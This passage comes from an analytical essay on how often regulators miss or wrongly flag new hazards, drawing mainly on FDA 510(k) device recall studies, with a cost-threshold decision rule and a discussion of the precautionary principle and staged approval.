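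We would expect both results if hazards pass down a chain of predicates, but also if some kinds of device fail more often than others. *A Delicate Balance* (Hall, 2011) found that infusion pumps and automatic defibrillators accounted for 28% of all Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009. A new pump usually cites an older pump as its predicate, so both are more likely than most devices to be recalled, even if reviewers judged every comparison correctly. Matching reduces this problem only for the characteristics the researchers matched on.

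FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the 510(k) route, according to a press report reproduced in the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. The comparison makes the agency's record look better than it is because it divides five years of recalls by decades of clearances, and many of the older devices are probably no longer on sale.

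### What caused the recalls

A stronger objection to the two studies of predicates is that companies correct their products all the time and such corrections count as recalls, as Eric Henry, a quality and regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, pointed out (Schmitt 2023, in *Expert*). He added that even a Class I recall may result from a change the company made after FDA cleared the device.

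Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, sorted recalls from 2003 to 2009 by the cause FDA had recorded. Manufacturing, materials and employee errors accounted for 52%, design for 28%, and poorly controlled changes to a product or process for 12%. Problems caused by novelty that reviewers missed are most likely to be in the last two groups, which also include many ordinary mistakes. Everhart and colleagues found that 11.4% of devices had recalls. If the same shares applied to those devices, design and change problems would affect just under 5% of cleared devices. The share recalled because of missed novelty would probably be well below that.

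Hall examined all 118 Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009 to see which problems a review before sale could in theory have found. He identified 43 such recalls among devices on the 510(k) route, mostly for design faults. He compared these with an estimated 19,873 submissions and concluded that changes to the 510(k) system could have affected at most 0.22% of submissions.

Hall advised a coalition with an interest in the 510(k) route and ran a small device company, both of which he disclosed. He also decided the cause of every recall himself. When he reclassified a tenth of them without seeing his first answers, he got the same results, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would have agreed. A bigger problem is that the 0.22% corresponds most closely to the 1.7% in the worked example, the share of passed products that turn out badly, and not to the 30% of new hazards that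 reviewers missed. If all 43 recalls involved new hazards that reviewers missed, the miss rate could be about 4% or 43%, depending on whether 1,000 submissions or only 100 had brought a new hazard. Hall's data don't show how many did.

Studies also disagree about how many recalls premarket review might have prevented. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, followed 193 devices that received full approval between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 35.2% of these devices had a serious recall and that the researchers traced 71.7% of recalls to causes that arose before approval. Hall traced 45% of recalls to premarket causes for the 510(k) route. The two studies covered different devices and may also have defined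 a premarket cause differently.

Most characteristics of the devices and their trials did not predict which devices would be recalled. The main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years.

### Comparing review routes

In 2011, *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* reported that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls (71%) involved devices that FDA had cleared by equivalence, through the 510(k) route, and only 21 involved fully approved ones. These counts alone don't show that 510(k) devices are more likely to be recalled, because nearly all devices that need review take that route.

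Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) corrected for this in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* by following every device that came to market from 2008 to 2017, of which 28,246 were cleared and 310 were fully approved. The estimated chance of recall within nine years of authorisation was 12.6% for cleared devices and 32.0% for fully approved ones, which had gone through the more demanding review. For Class I recalls, it was 0.9% and 5.8%.

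This doesn't mean that full approval makes devices dangerous, because FDA reserves it for pacemakers, heart valves and other products that can kill when they fail. To learn whether FDA chose the right route for each device, researchers would need to compare similar devices that took different routes, but FDA's rules are meant to send similar devices down the same route.

The recall rate also depends on what counts as one device. Companies modify fully approved devices through applications called supplements, and Dubin and colleagues counted each device once, however many supplements it had. An earlier study found a Class I recall rate of 0.45% among nearly 6,000 fully approved devices, less than a tenth of the rate Dubin and colleagues found. They suspect the earlier study counted each supplement as a separate device.

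FDA treats each supplement as a change to a device it has already approved. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, followed 373 approved devices with nearly 10,800 supplements, of which only 1.2% were of the type that requires clinical data. Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This may mean that small changes add up to hazards nobody examined. But heavy use of a device could lead to both more modifications and more reported faults.

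The study describes two cases in which the modifications themselves failed. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St Jude Medical's Riata were wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. FDA approved both as supplements to devices from the mid-1990s. Doctors implanted the wires in hundreds of thousands of patients before the makers recalled them, in 2007 and 2011, for failing too often.

*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* gives the closest figure to a count of reclassified products, citing a 2009 GAO report. From 2003 to 2007, FDA reviewed 342 submissions for devices in the highest risk class through the 510(k) route and cleared 228 of them. GAO concluded that FDA should either move these types of device to a lower class or require full approval for them. Moving a device down would mean that its old class had been too strict, while requiring full approval would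 mean that its review had been too lenient. The 228 clearances therefore don't directly measure error, because they combine two opposite mistakes and many may involve neither.

FDA sometimes designates a device as a breakthrough and also clears it as substantially equivalent to an older one. Its Breakthrough Devices Program can speed up the development and review of promising devices for serious conditions. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that more than half of the breakthrough devices authorised in 2024 came through the 510(k) route, which requires substantial equivalence. The two decisions can be consistent, because a device can qualify as a breakthrough by working better than its rivals without using new technology. By mid-2025, 17 of 160 authorised breakthrough devices (10.6%) had been recalled, close to the 11.4%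 for cleared devices generally, although many of the 160 had been on sale for only a short time.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices generally. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall.

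AI devices have had a higher rate of early recalls than 510(k) devices overall, but the gap mostly closes within five years. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Maisel's figures for all 510(k) devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 were 1.6% and 7.4%. The early recalls might mean that FDA's comparisons with older devices miss faults peculiar to AI. However, the narrowing gap suggests that companies find faults in AI devices sooner, more than it suggests that the devices have many more faults, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ. Software faults may also be easier to detect than slow wear in a hip implant.

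A later study weakens the link with clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had a recall. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, there was only weak evidence that lacking a study raised the risk. Whether the AI was part of a physical device was a much stronger predictor, as 12.1% of these devices had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. Some recalls of AI devices may therefore have little to do with the AI.

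The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them. An agency that compares only the accuracy of two programs could easily miss such hazards.

### Inspections and second opinions

Much less data is available outside medicine. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that the owner of an American reactor screens about 475 changes per unit each year under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines which changes need approval. Only about 5 go on to a full evaluation against the eight criteria. Most of the opportunities to miss a new hazard are therefore among the 470 that are screened out, as the new circuit boards at Shearon Harris initially were.

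The public can search violations in the NRC's *Inspection Findings Search Dashboard*, but counting the wrong 50.59 evaluations there would not give an error rate, because NRC inspectors do not routinely document minor violations in their reports. Calculating a rate would also require the number of evaluations inspectors checked and a sample that did not favour suspicious ones.

In the European Union, certifiers called notified bodies assess medical devices before sale. For some high-risk devices, a panel of experts then decides whether other experts should give an opinion on the certifier's assessment. The European Commission lists the novelty of the device or the medical procedure among the criteria for that decision. The European Medicines Agency reports in *Medical devices* that the panel screened 48 applications in 2023 and asked for an opinion on one.

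*How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* (Hoogervorst, Nelissen and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed with the certifier in most published opinions and criticised the quality of the clinical studies. This is worrying, but it can't be generalised to the devices that the screening panel let through, because the panel had picked out the reviewed devices as more doubtful. The experts were also objecting to the evidence, which may be weak even when the certifier has judged the device's novelty correctly.

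### Why none of these figures is a base rate

Estimating how often regulators miss novelty requires a defined group of decisions and a reliable way to identify the wrong ones. Recalls are a poor way to identify them because they include packaging errors and contaminated batches but leave out harms that never led to a recall. Dubin and colleagues (2021) note that Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilisation implant without a recall. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip injured far more people than many products in Class I recalls did, but its recall was only Class II.

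A successful finding of novelty also tends to prevent the injuries that would have shown it was needed. If an agency requires a wireless pump to return to a safe rate when the signal drops, and the pump does so, there will be no injuries from signal loss. Someone who looks only at the pump's safety record could conclude that the requirement was unnecessary. Products that an agency flags as novel therefore differ from those it passes both in their original hazards and in what their makers had to do about them.

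If the agency refuses a product, nobody sees how it would have performed. The company may redesign it, sell it abroad or give up, and some companies never apply because they expect a refusal. Nuclear operators put off digital upgrades for this reason, and inspection reports don't record upgrades that didn't happen. The available figures therefore cover almost only cases where regulators failed to recognise that a technology was new. Even a perfect recall database would contain almost nothing about cases where they wrongly treated a technology as new.

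### What the well-known cases can and cannot show

The table gives the first judgement in twelve well-documented cases and what happened to it later.

| Case | First judgement | Later revision | Which error, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in weakened bacteria | Strict special controls, 1976 | NIH began relaxing them within three years | False novelty in hindsight, but reasonable caution |
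| Digital controls in reactors | NRC draft: review essentially all safety-related ones, 1992 | NRC dropped the blanket position, 1995 | False novelty for simple devices |
| Vaginal mesh for prolapse | Equivalent to earlier mesh, 2002 | Highest risk class, 2016; sales ended, 2019 | Missed novelty |
| Metal-on-metal hips | Cleared by equivalence | Full approval required, 2016 | Missed novelty, despite the right risk class |
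| Sprint Fidelis and Riata wires | Modifications of approved devices | Recalls, 2007 and 2011 | Unclear: existing tests might have been enough if done well |
| Boeing 787 battery | Novel, with special conditions, 2007 | Two failures and grounding, 2013 | Neither: right about novelty, poorly tested |
| 737 MAX flight control software | An addition to an existing system | Two crashes; reviewers thought it novel, 2019 | Missed novelty, with a poor safety analysis |
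| Shearon Harris circuit boards | Owner saw no need for evaluation, 2012 | NRC said approval was needed, 2013 | Wrong under the rule, with no known harm |
| Air taxis | FAA managers preferred aeroplane rules, 2018 | Powered-lift category, 2022 | Unclear: FAA changed course before service began |
| Gene-edited hornless cattle | Company: same outcome as breeding | FDA scientists found stray bacterial DNA, 2019 | Missed novelty by the company, probably minor |
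| Gene-edited plants in the EU | Full GMO rules, 2018 | Exemptions for many, from 2028 | Disputed |
| Nanomaterials in the EU | Existing law largely enough, 2008 | New clauses in several laws | Disputed |

Four of the twelve cases look like missed novelty and two like false novelty. These cases are well documented because of a crash, a recall, a lawsuit or a political dispute, so the counts don't establish that agencies miss a new hazard a third of the time, or twice as often as they raise a false alarm.

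In the worked example, reviewers made 15 misses, 95 false alarms and 890 correct decisions. Suppose one miss in three leads to a public inquiry, but only one false alarm in fifty becomes a scandal. A historian would find five famous misses and about two famous false alarms. Misses would seem more than twice as common as false alarms, although false alarms were about six times as common. Almost none of the 890 correct decisions would appear in the history.

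Famous cases are good evidence of how errors happen, but not of how often. The 737 MAX software alone shows that regulators can overlook a new use of something with a familiar name.

### What can be said, and what data would do better

For American medical devices cleared by comparison with existing ones, recalls that might reflect a missed novelty probably amount to a few per cent of clearances at most, and serious recalls to well under 1%. An unknown number of other harms never led to a recall. These figures don't show whether reviewers catch nearly all new hazards or miss a large share of them. Nuclear power and aviation have too few public records of ordinary decisions for even a rough estimate like this, and no field has a sound estimate of how often regulators wrongly judge a technology to be new.

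Agencies could do much better by recording why they judged a product familiar and which hazards they compared. If the product later failed, investigators could check whether reviewers had considered the hazard and which rule was supposed to control it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, show that part of this is already possible. They used a language model to read the public summaries of more than 1,200 AI devices, extract the declared differences between each device and its predicate, and link those differences to later reports of injuries and malfunctions.

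Devices with changed hardware had 2.5 times the rate of first reports. A change in intended use, which can disqualify a device from the 510(k) route, was not clearly associated with reports. This is a weak test of FDA's criteria, because devices with disqualifying changes should not be in the data, and the model's labels for intended use matched human readers' only 70% of the time. Companies also leave a lot out of the public summaries. FDA has the full submissions and could run the same analysis on them.

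Blind second reviews would help to estimate how many hazards nobody has found. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the 1,000 applications in the worked example, and later tests confirm which of their flags were right. Each finds 35 new hazards, with 25 in common, so the second reviewer found 71% of the first one's hazards. If the second reviewer also found 71% of all the new hazards, the total is about 35 ÷ 0.71, or 49, close to the true 50.

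The method assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is risky, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed. If the reviewers had the same training and shared 32 of their 35 findings, the estimate would be only 38, and the agency would think it had found nearly everything. The agency should therefore choose reviewers with different backgrounds and treat the result as a minimum.

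Implants need patient registries as well, since some faults take years to appear. Hoogervorst and colleagues warn that a bad version of an implant can go unnoticed if a registry groups it with better versions that surgeons use more often. To detect significant changes that were wrongly treated as minor, a registry would have to record every version separately, including those whose makers called the change trivial.

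To measure false novelty, an agency could record whether each extra review changed the design, added a test or found a hazard. Reviews that did none of these might be false alarms, although a company may have designed more carefully because it expected a review. An agency could also compare products on either side of a numerical limit. From 2028, an edited plant with 20 genetic changes may be exempt from the EU's GMO assessment, while one with 21 will need it. The two should be almost equally hazardous, so assessments of plants just over the limit would show whether exempting those just under it misses hazards or avoids unnecessary work. The comparison will work only if developers do not keep to 20 changes to avoid assessment.

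## What each error does to oversight, and how to decide under doubt

An agency that does not know how often it misjudges novelty still has to decide on the next application. To decide sensibly, it needs to know what harm each mistake does. Missed novelty mostly injures people who use a product or live near it, while false novelty mostly hurts people who would have been better off with the product. Both mistakes also affect how well the agency can supervise products later.

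### What missed novelty costs

When reviewers treat a product as familiar, they ask for less evidence. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) cites a random sample of 1,000 devices that the FDA cleared by comparison with older ones. Only 17.5% had any published research. Companies may have sent the FDA unpublished data, but surgeons choosing between devices could not have read it.

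A poor comparison can also leave a company with the wrong evidence. *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) describes a machine that treats depression by applying a magnetic field to part of the brain. FDA reviewed it with electroconvulsive therapy as the predicate, although that treatment uses an electric current to cause a seizure. The manufacturer, Neuronetics, did not indicate to FDA that it had compared the two directly. It ran a nine-week trial against a sham treatment. The real treatment did better by 1.7 points on a 60-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A finding of equivalence to the predicate would have been hard to interpret, because electroconvulsive therapy is a powerful treatment with serious side effects and the new machine seemed both weaker and gentler. FDA eventually allowed the machine onto the market in 2008 through the De Novo route.

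When regulators mistake a new technology for a familiar one, they can also miss the evidence of their error, because after sale companies and agencies look for the failures they already know. Suppose FDA had cleared the radio-controlled infusion pump as an ordinary pump. The maker would not have had to record the commands the pump received, so after an overdose investigators might be unable to tell whether the radio link was at fault. They would probably file the case with other wrong doses, and the total might rise too little for anyone to notice.

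The error can also spread along a chain of predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) cites an estimate that about 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a recalled predicate. An agency should therefore take more care over the first product with a new feature than that product's sales alone would justify.

### What false novelty costs

False novelty adds delay and expense. Lewin (2012) reports in *Medical Device Innovation in America* that FDA took almost three times as long to review a device for full approval as to compare one with an older device, and charged the company about fifty times as much. If the company needed clinical trials, they added four or five years and $15 million to $20 million. If the device brings no new hazard, most of this time and money is wasted, and patients use an older device in the meantime.

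The people a delay harms are hard to identify. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) mention that beta-blockers, drugs that reduce strain on the heart, reached the United States late. A critic of the FDA estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study confirming it.

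In a nuclear plant, a delayed upgrade keeps worn circuits in service. The old equipment does not have to pass the review that holds up its replacement, so it is easy to leave its failures out of the comparison.

Delay is harder on small companies. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about seven months, or 34%, longer than the companies that followed. Small companies were less likely to go first. Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once FDA published guidelines for the type of device. Much of the delay thus seems to come from uncertainty about what evidence to ask for, and an agency can reduce that uncertainty without weakening its review.

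Established companies may also benefit from an agency's caution. *Closing the gap* (2022), a report by the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the British government, warns that existing firms know the rules best and can argue persuasively for keeping barriers that shut out competitors.

Unnecessary reviews also take time from staff who look for real hazards. At the rates in the earlier worked example, nearly three-quarters of the in-depth reviews would find nothing, while the 15 hazards reviewers missed would get no attention.

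### Why applicants call one product both new and familiar

A costly review gives companies a reason to play down what is new, as Boeing's staff did when they worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work. But the same companies want to look original to investors, who want a product that rivals cannot match, and to patent offices, which grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious. Health insurers, like regulators, give companies a reason to play down novelty. *Measuring the Value of Firm-level Innovation in the Medical Device Industry* (2020) explains that companies face far more uncertainty about payment when a device is novel enough to need its own billing code.

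The two descriptions can both be true. Lewin explains that a patent covers particular technical features, whereas the 510(k) comparison concerns the safety and effectiveness of the whole device. A pump with a new valve may deliver drugs as safely as an older pump. American courts have therefore mostly refused to treat a company's claim of equivalence as an admission that its invention is not new or that it infringes someone else's patent.

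Some companies have gone further and given two agencies opposite accounts of the same fact. In 2012, Belcher Pharmaceuticals applied to FDA to sell an adrenaline injection. It proposed making the solution more acidic during manufacture than in an earlier product, and called this a very minor change that needed no more stability studies. When FDA asked for more data, consultants advised Belcher to return to the earlier acidity range, which its application had labelled "old", because keeping the change would delay approval. Belcher did so, then told the patent office that the same range was a "critical" discovery. In *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the patent was unenforceable because Belcher's chief science officer had deliberately withheld information about earlier products.

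MD+DI's *How 510k Submission Can Affect Your Patent* describes an older case in which Bruno, a stairlift maker, told FDA that its lift was "similar in design and function" to two rivals' products while seeking a patent on it. Bruno later conceded that the patent was invalid.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) cited both cases in *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue* (2022). The notice tells applicants to keep their statements to different agencies consistent, and not to keep information from the patent office by separating their patent lawyers from their FDA lawyers. Chun (2022) argued in *Get Your Story Straight* that the notice went far beyond requiring candour. A safety agency could use the same idea in reverse, by asking for a company's patent applications and investor presentations and checking whether they describe a feature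 as new when the company has told the agency it is ordinary.

Two studies test parts of this account indirectly. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 software-heavy devices with the public summaries of their 510(k) files. Companies advertised 15 of the devices (12.6%) as using AI or related techniques, although the summaries did not mention AI. One advertisement described an ultrasound machine as having "cutting-edge AI". The researchers did not investigate the companies' motives, and some of the advertisements may simply have exaggerated ordinary software.

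Marcus, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*, searched medical journals and found 218 devices that no earlier clinical study had described. FDA eventually authorised 99 of them, 78 as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, but it was the researchers, not the makers, who had labelled them new. *Beyond the 510(k)* (2024) reports just under 30 De Novo requests a year, compared with just under 3,000 clearances by equivalence. Such figures could arise because companies hide novelty or because the industry mostly makes small improvements. A direct test would compare the patent and the 510(k) file for each device, which neither study of individual devices did.

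### When a fuller review is worth its cost

An agency can compare the costs of the two errors with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a product brings a hazard nobody has recognised, L the loss the hazard would cause, R the cost of a fuller review, and e the chance that the review would catch the hazard. The review prevents an average loss of p × e × L, so it is worth doing if

p × e × L > R, or equivalently p > R ÷ (e × L).

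If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the review, and the review catches half of all hazards, the threshold for p is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. If the review catches 80%, the threshold falls to 1.25%. In the worked example, 15 of the 870 products that passed as familiar had new hazards. That is 1.7%, which lies between the two thresholds. The table applies the rule to all 870 products.

| Chance of catching a hazard | Threshold for p | Hazards caught | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net result |
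|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 7.5 | 750R | 870R | −120R |
| 80% | 1.25% | 12 | 1,200R | 870R | +330R |

The agency need not treat all 870 alike. If 200 of them have changed hardware and contain 10 of the 15 hazards, p for that group is 5%. Reviewing only those 200 would cost 200R and prevent a loss of 500R, even if the review caught only half the hazards. The other 670 would have a p of 0.75%, which is below both thresholds.

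R should include what patients lose while they wait for a review, as well as the money spent on staff and trials. If waiting doubles R, the threshold also doubles.

Real figures suggest that full clinical trials aren't justified for every device. Hall estimated that better premarket review could have affected at most 0.22% of 510(k) submissions. If p is 0.22% and a review catches half the hazards, L must exceed about 900 times R to justify the review. For a $15 million trial, L would have to be nearly $14 billion. For comparison, Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims over its recalled metal hips. For a $50,000 second expert opinion, L would have to be only about $45 million. Hall counted only the most serious recalls, so the true p may be higher, although some of those recalls probably had nothing to do with novelty.

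### Where the rule strains

The agency rarely knows p. To estimate a p of about 1.7% to within 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would have to examine about 7,000 products thoroughly. It can more easily calculate the threshold first and then judge whether p could plausibly be above it. The NRC in effect assumed that p was above the threshold in its 1995 rule that doubt counts as novelty. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor's trip system but wasteful for a pressure recorder.

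The calculation also depends on whether harm can be reversed. L is fairly small if a company can withdraw a product after the first few injuries. It is much larger for an implant that surgeons can remove only with another operation, or for an AI model whose weights anyone can copy. When harm is hard to reverse, waiting has an extra benefit, because the agency can still approve the product after learning more. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm when patients die before they can get a better treatment.

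The company pays for much of the review, but other people bear most of the loss. If a company expects to pay only a tenth of L in compensation, its own threshold is ten times too high, 20% instead of 2%, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company. The formula also treats a dollar saved by a manufacturer as equal to a dollar of harm to a patient who had no say. The Regulatory Horizons Council advises regulators to ask whether people could protect themselves or recover, and whether money could compensate them. An agency that gives extra weight to such harms can lower its threshold, but it should state the weight openly.

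### Whether scientists should weigh the costs of error

The decision rule expresses in arithmetic an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953, now known as the argument from inductive risk:

1. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
2. Scientists accept hypotheses, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

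Conclusion: scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would want much better evidence about the drug.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. A scientist who tests a batch of vaccine may not know whether it is meant for children or for animals, and how serious a mistake would be depends on which it is. No single standard of evidence would suit both uses, but a probability would be useful for either.

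Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Heather Douglas later added that the consequences of error also matter at earlier stages of research. In a 2000 paper, she discussed pathologists who counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to the pollutant dioxin. Someone has to classify a borderline slide before anyone can calculate a probability, and either choice makes one kind of error more likely. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that science which informs public policy should not even aim to be free of values.

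The dispute continues. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that practical constraints, including the form in which advisers must report their results, make value judgements unavoidable. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply.

Safety agencies cannot follow Jeffrey fully, since they have to make decisions, such as whether FDA clears a device. But they can separate much of the scientific work from the decision, as he suggested. Technical staff could report a range for p and explain how it would change if they classified borderline results differently. A senior official could then set the threshold and publish the reasons for it. A company or patient group could challenge the science or the values without having to guess which one the decision was based on.

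### How applicants change the odds

The chance of an unrecognised hazard depends partly on the agency's conduct, because that conduct affects what companies choose to submit and when. Carpenter and Ting model this as a game in which a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator has a higher standard for approval. The company can pay for tests whose results the regulator also sees. It can then submit the product, test again or give up.

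A regulator interprets a submission differently depending on how much testing costs the company. A large, experienced company can test cheaply, so an early submission gives the regulator some reason to think the company has no serious doubts about its product. A small company with a poor product may submit early because it cannot afford more tests. The regulator therefore approves more early submissions from large companies, including more bad products, and wrongly rejects more good products from small ones. The pattern reverses after long testing, because a small company that has paid for many tests probably believes in its product, while a large company can keep testing at little cost.

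Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about bad approvals on American drugs. For 196 drugs approved from 1976 to 1985, they counted the lines of serious warnings that the FDA later added to the label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether companies had withdrawn them from at least one other highly developed country (6.1%) or had never introduced them in five or more such countries (2.9%). Support for the prediction about short testing was mixed. The prediction about long testing had more support, since among larger companies, those with more experience had fewer bad approvals. But a company may keep a drug out of a country for commercial reasons, and there were too few clear cases of wrongful rejection to study.

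Similar reasoning applies to the choice between calling a product new and calling it familiar, although the model does not include that choice. If an agency announced that every new type of battery would get a fuller review, some companies would keep their old batteries, others would test new ones more thoroughly before applying, and a few might describe the change as something else. So the value of p that the agency measured before the announcement would no longer be correct.

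### The precautionary principle

When nobody can estimate p, some people appeal to the precautionary principle. Mild versions, such as those of the EU and the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, rule out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but they don't specify how much evidence of a threat an agency needs before it can act. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity.

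Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks. Applied to digital reactor controls, it would forbid both installing the upgrade, because the software might have faults, and keeping the analogue circuits, because they are worn. People avoid this contradiction only by ignoring one of the two risks, usually the familiar one.

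The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. He would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when there are no reliable probabilities, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-makers care little about the gains they give up. This answers Sunstein's objection but excludes most medical devices, because patients care a lot about the benefits of a better device.

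Critics also say that precaution produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, examined 88 cases that people had cited as unnecessary regulation and found only four that clearly were. Many of the rest involved real risks or unsettled scientific questions. This is good evidence that critics' lists are unreliable, but it doesn't measure how often precaution is mistaken, because few people write about ordinary products delayed by an extra year of review.

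### Keeping a classification provisional

An agency can also treat its first judgement as provisional, for example by scheduling a review. In 1990 Congress told FDA to close the exception that let metal-on-metal hips and other old types of high-risk device use the 510(k) route, by either requiring full approval for each type or moving it to a lower class. Lewin found that FDA had not finished 22 years later. Companies could keep selling the devices in the meantime.

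An expiry date reverses this, because permission ends unless someone renews it. The EU approves the active ingredients of pesticides for limited periods, usually ten years at first. It approved the insecticide chlorpyrifos in 2006 and refused to renew it in January 2020, after its food safety authority raised concerns about damage to DNA and to children's developing brains. The expiry date forced officials to review the chemical again, but the review ran late, so they extended the original 2016 deadline. Expiry dates therefore work only if the agency has enough staff to finish reviews on time.

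In a regulatory sandbox, an agency lets selected companies try a product on a limited number of customers under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The Regulatory Horizons Council wants British regulators to use sandboxes more. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. This is evidence that sandboxes reassure investors, but it does not show whether they reveal hazards. Companies with the least to hide may also be the most likely to volunteer for supervision.

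Staged approval lets a product on to the market on early evidence and requires more later, much as FDA's change control plans set conditions for future changes. Since 1992, FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases because they improve a laboratory result or shrink a tumour, on condition that the company then tests whether patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 of these approvals for cancer drugs, at least five years after each was granted. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 (43%). FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, including some without evidence that patients lived longer or better, and companies had withdrawn 10.

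Limiting the number of people exposed makes a late or lenient second stage less dangerous. Suppose regulators had at first allowed only 1,000 of the 93,000 patients who received DePuy's metal-on-metal hips to get them, and had followed those 1,000 for five years. At the failure rate in the British registry, about 125 would have needed another operation, enough to reveal the problem. The other 92,000 could have had a different hip. But if the metal hips had proved better than the alternatives, the 92,000 would have had to wait five years or accept a worse hip.
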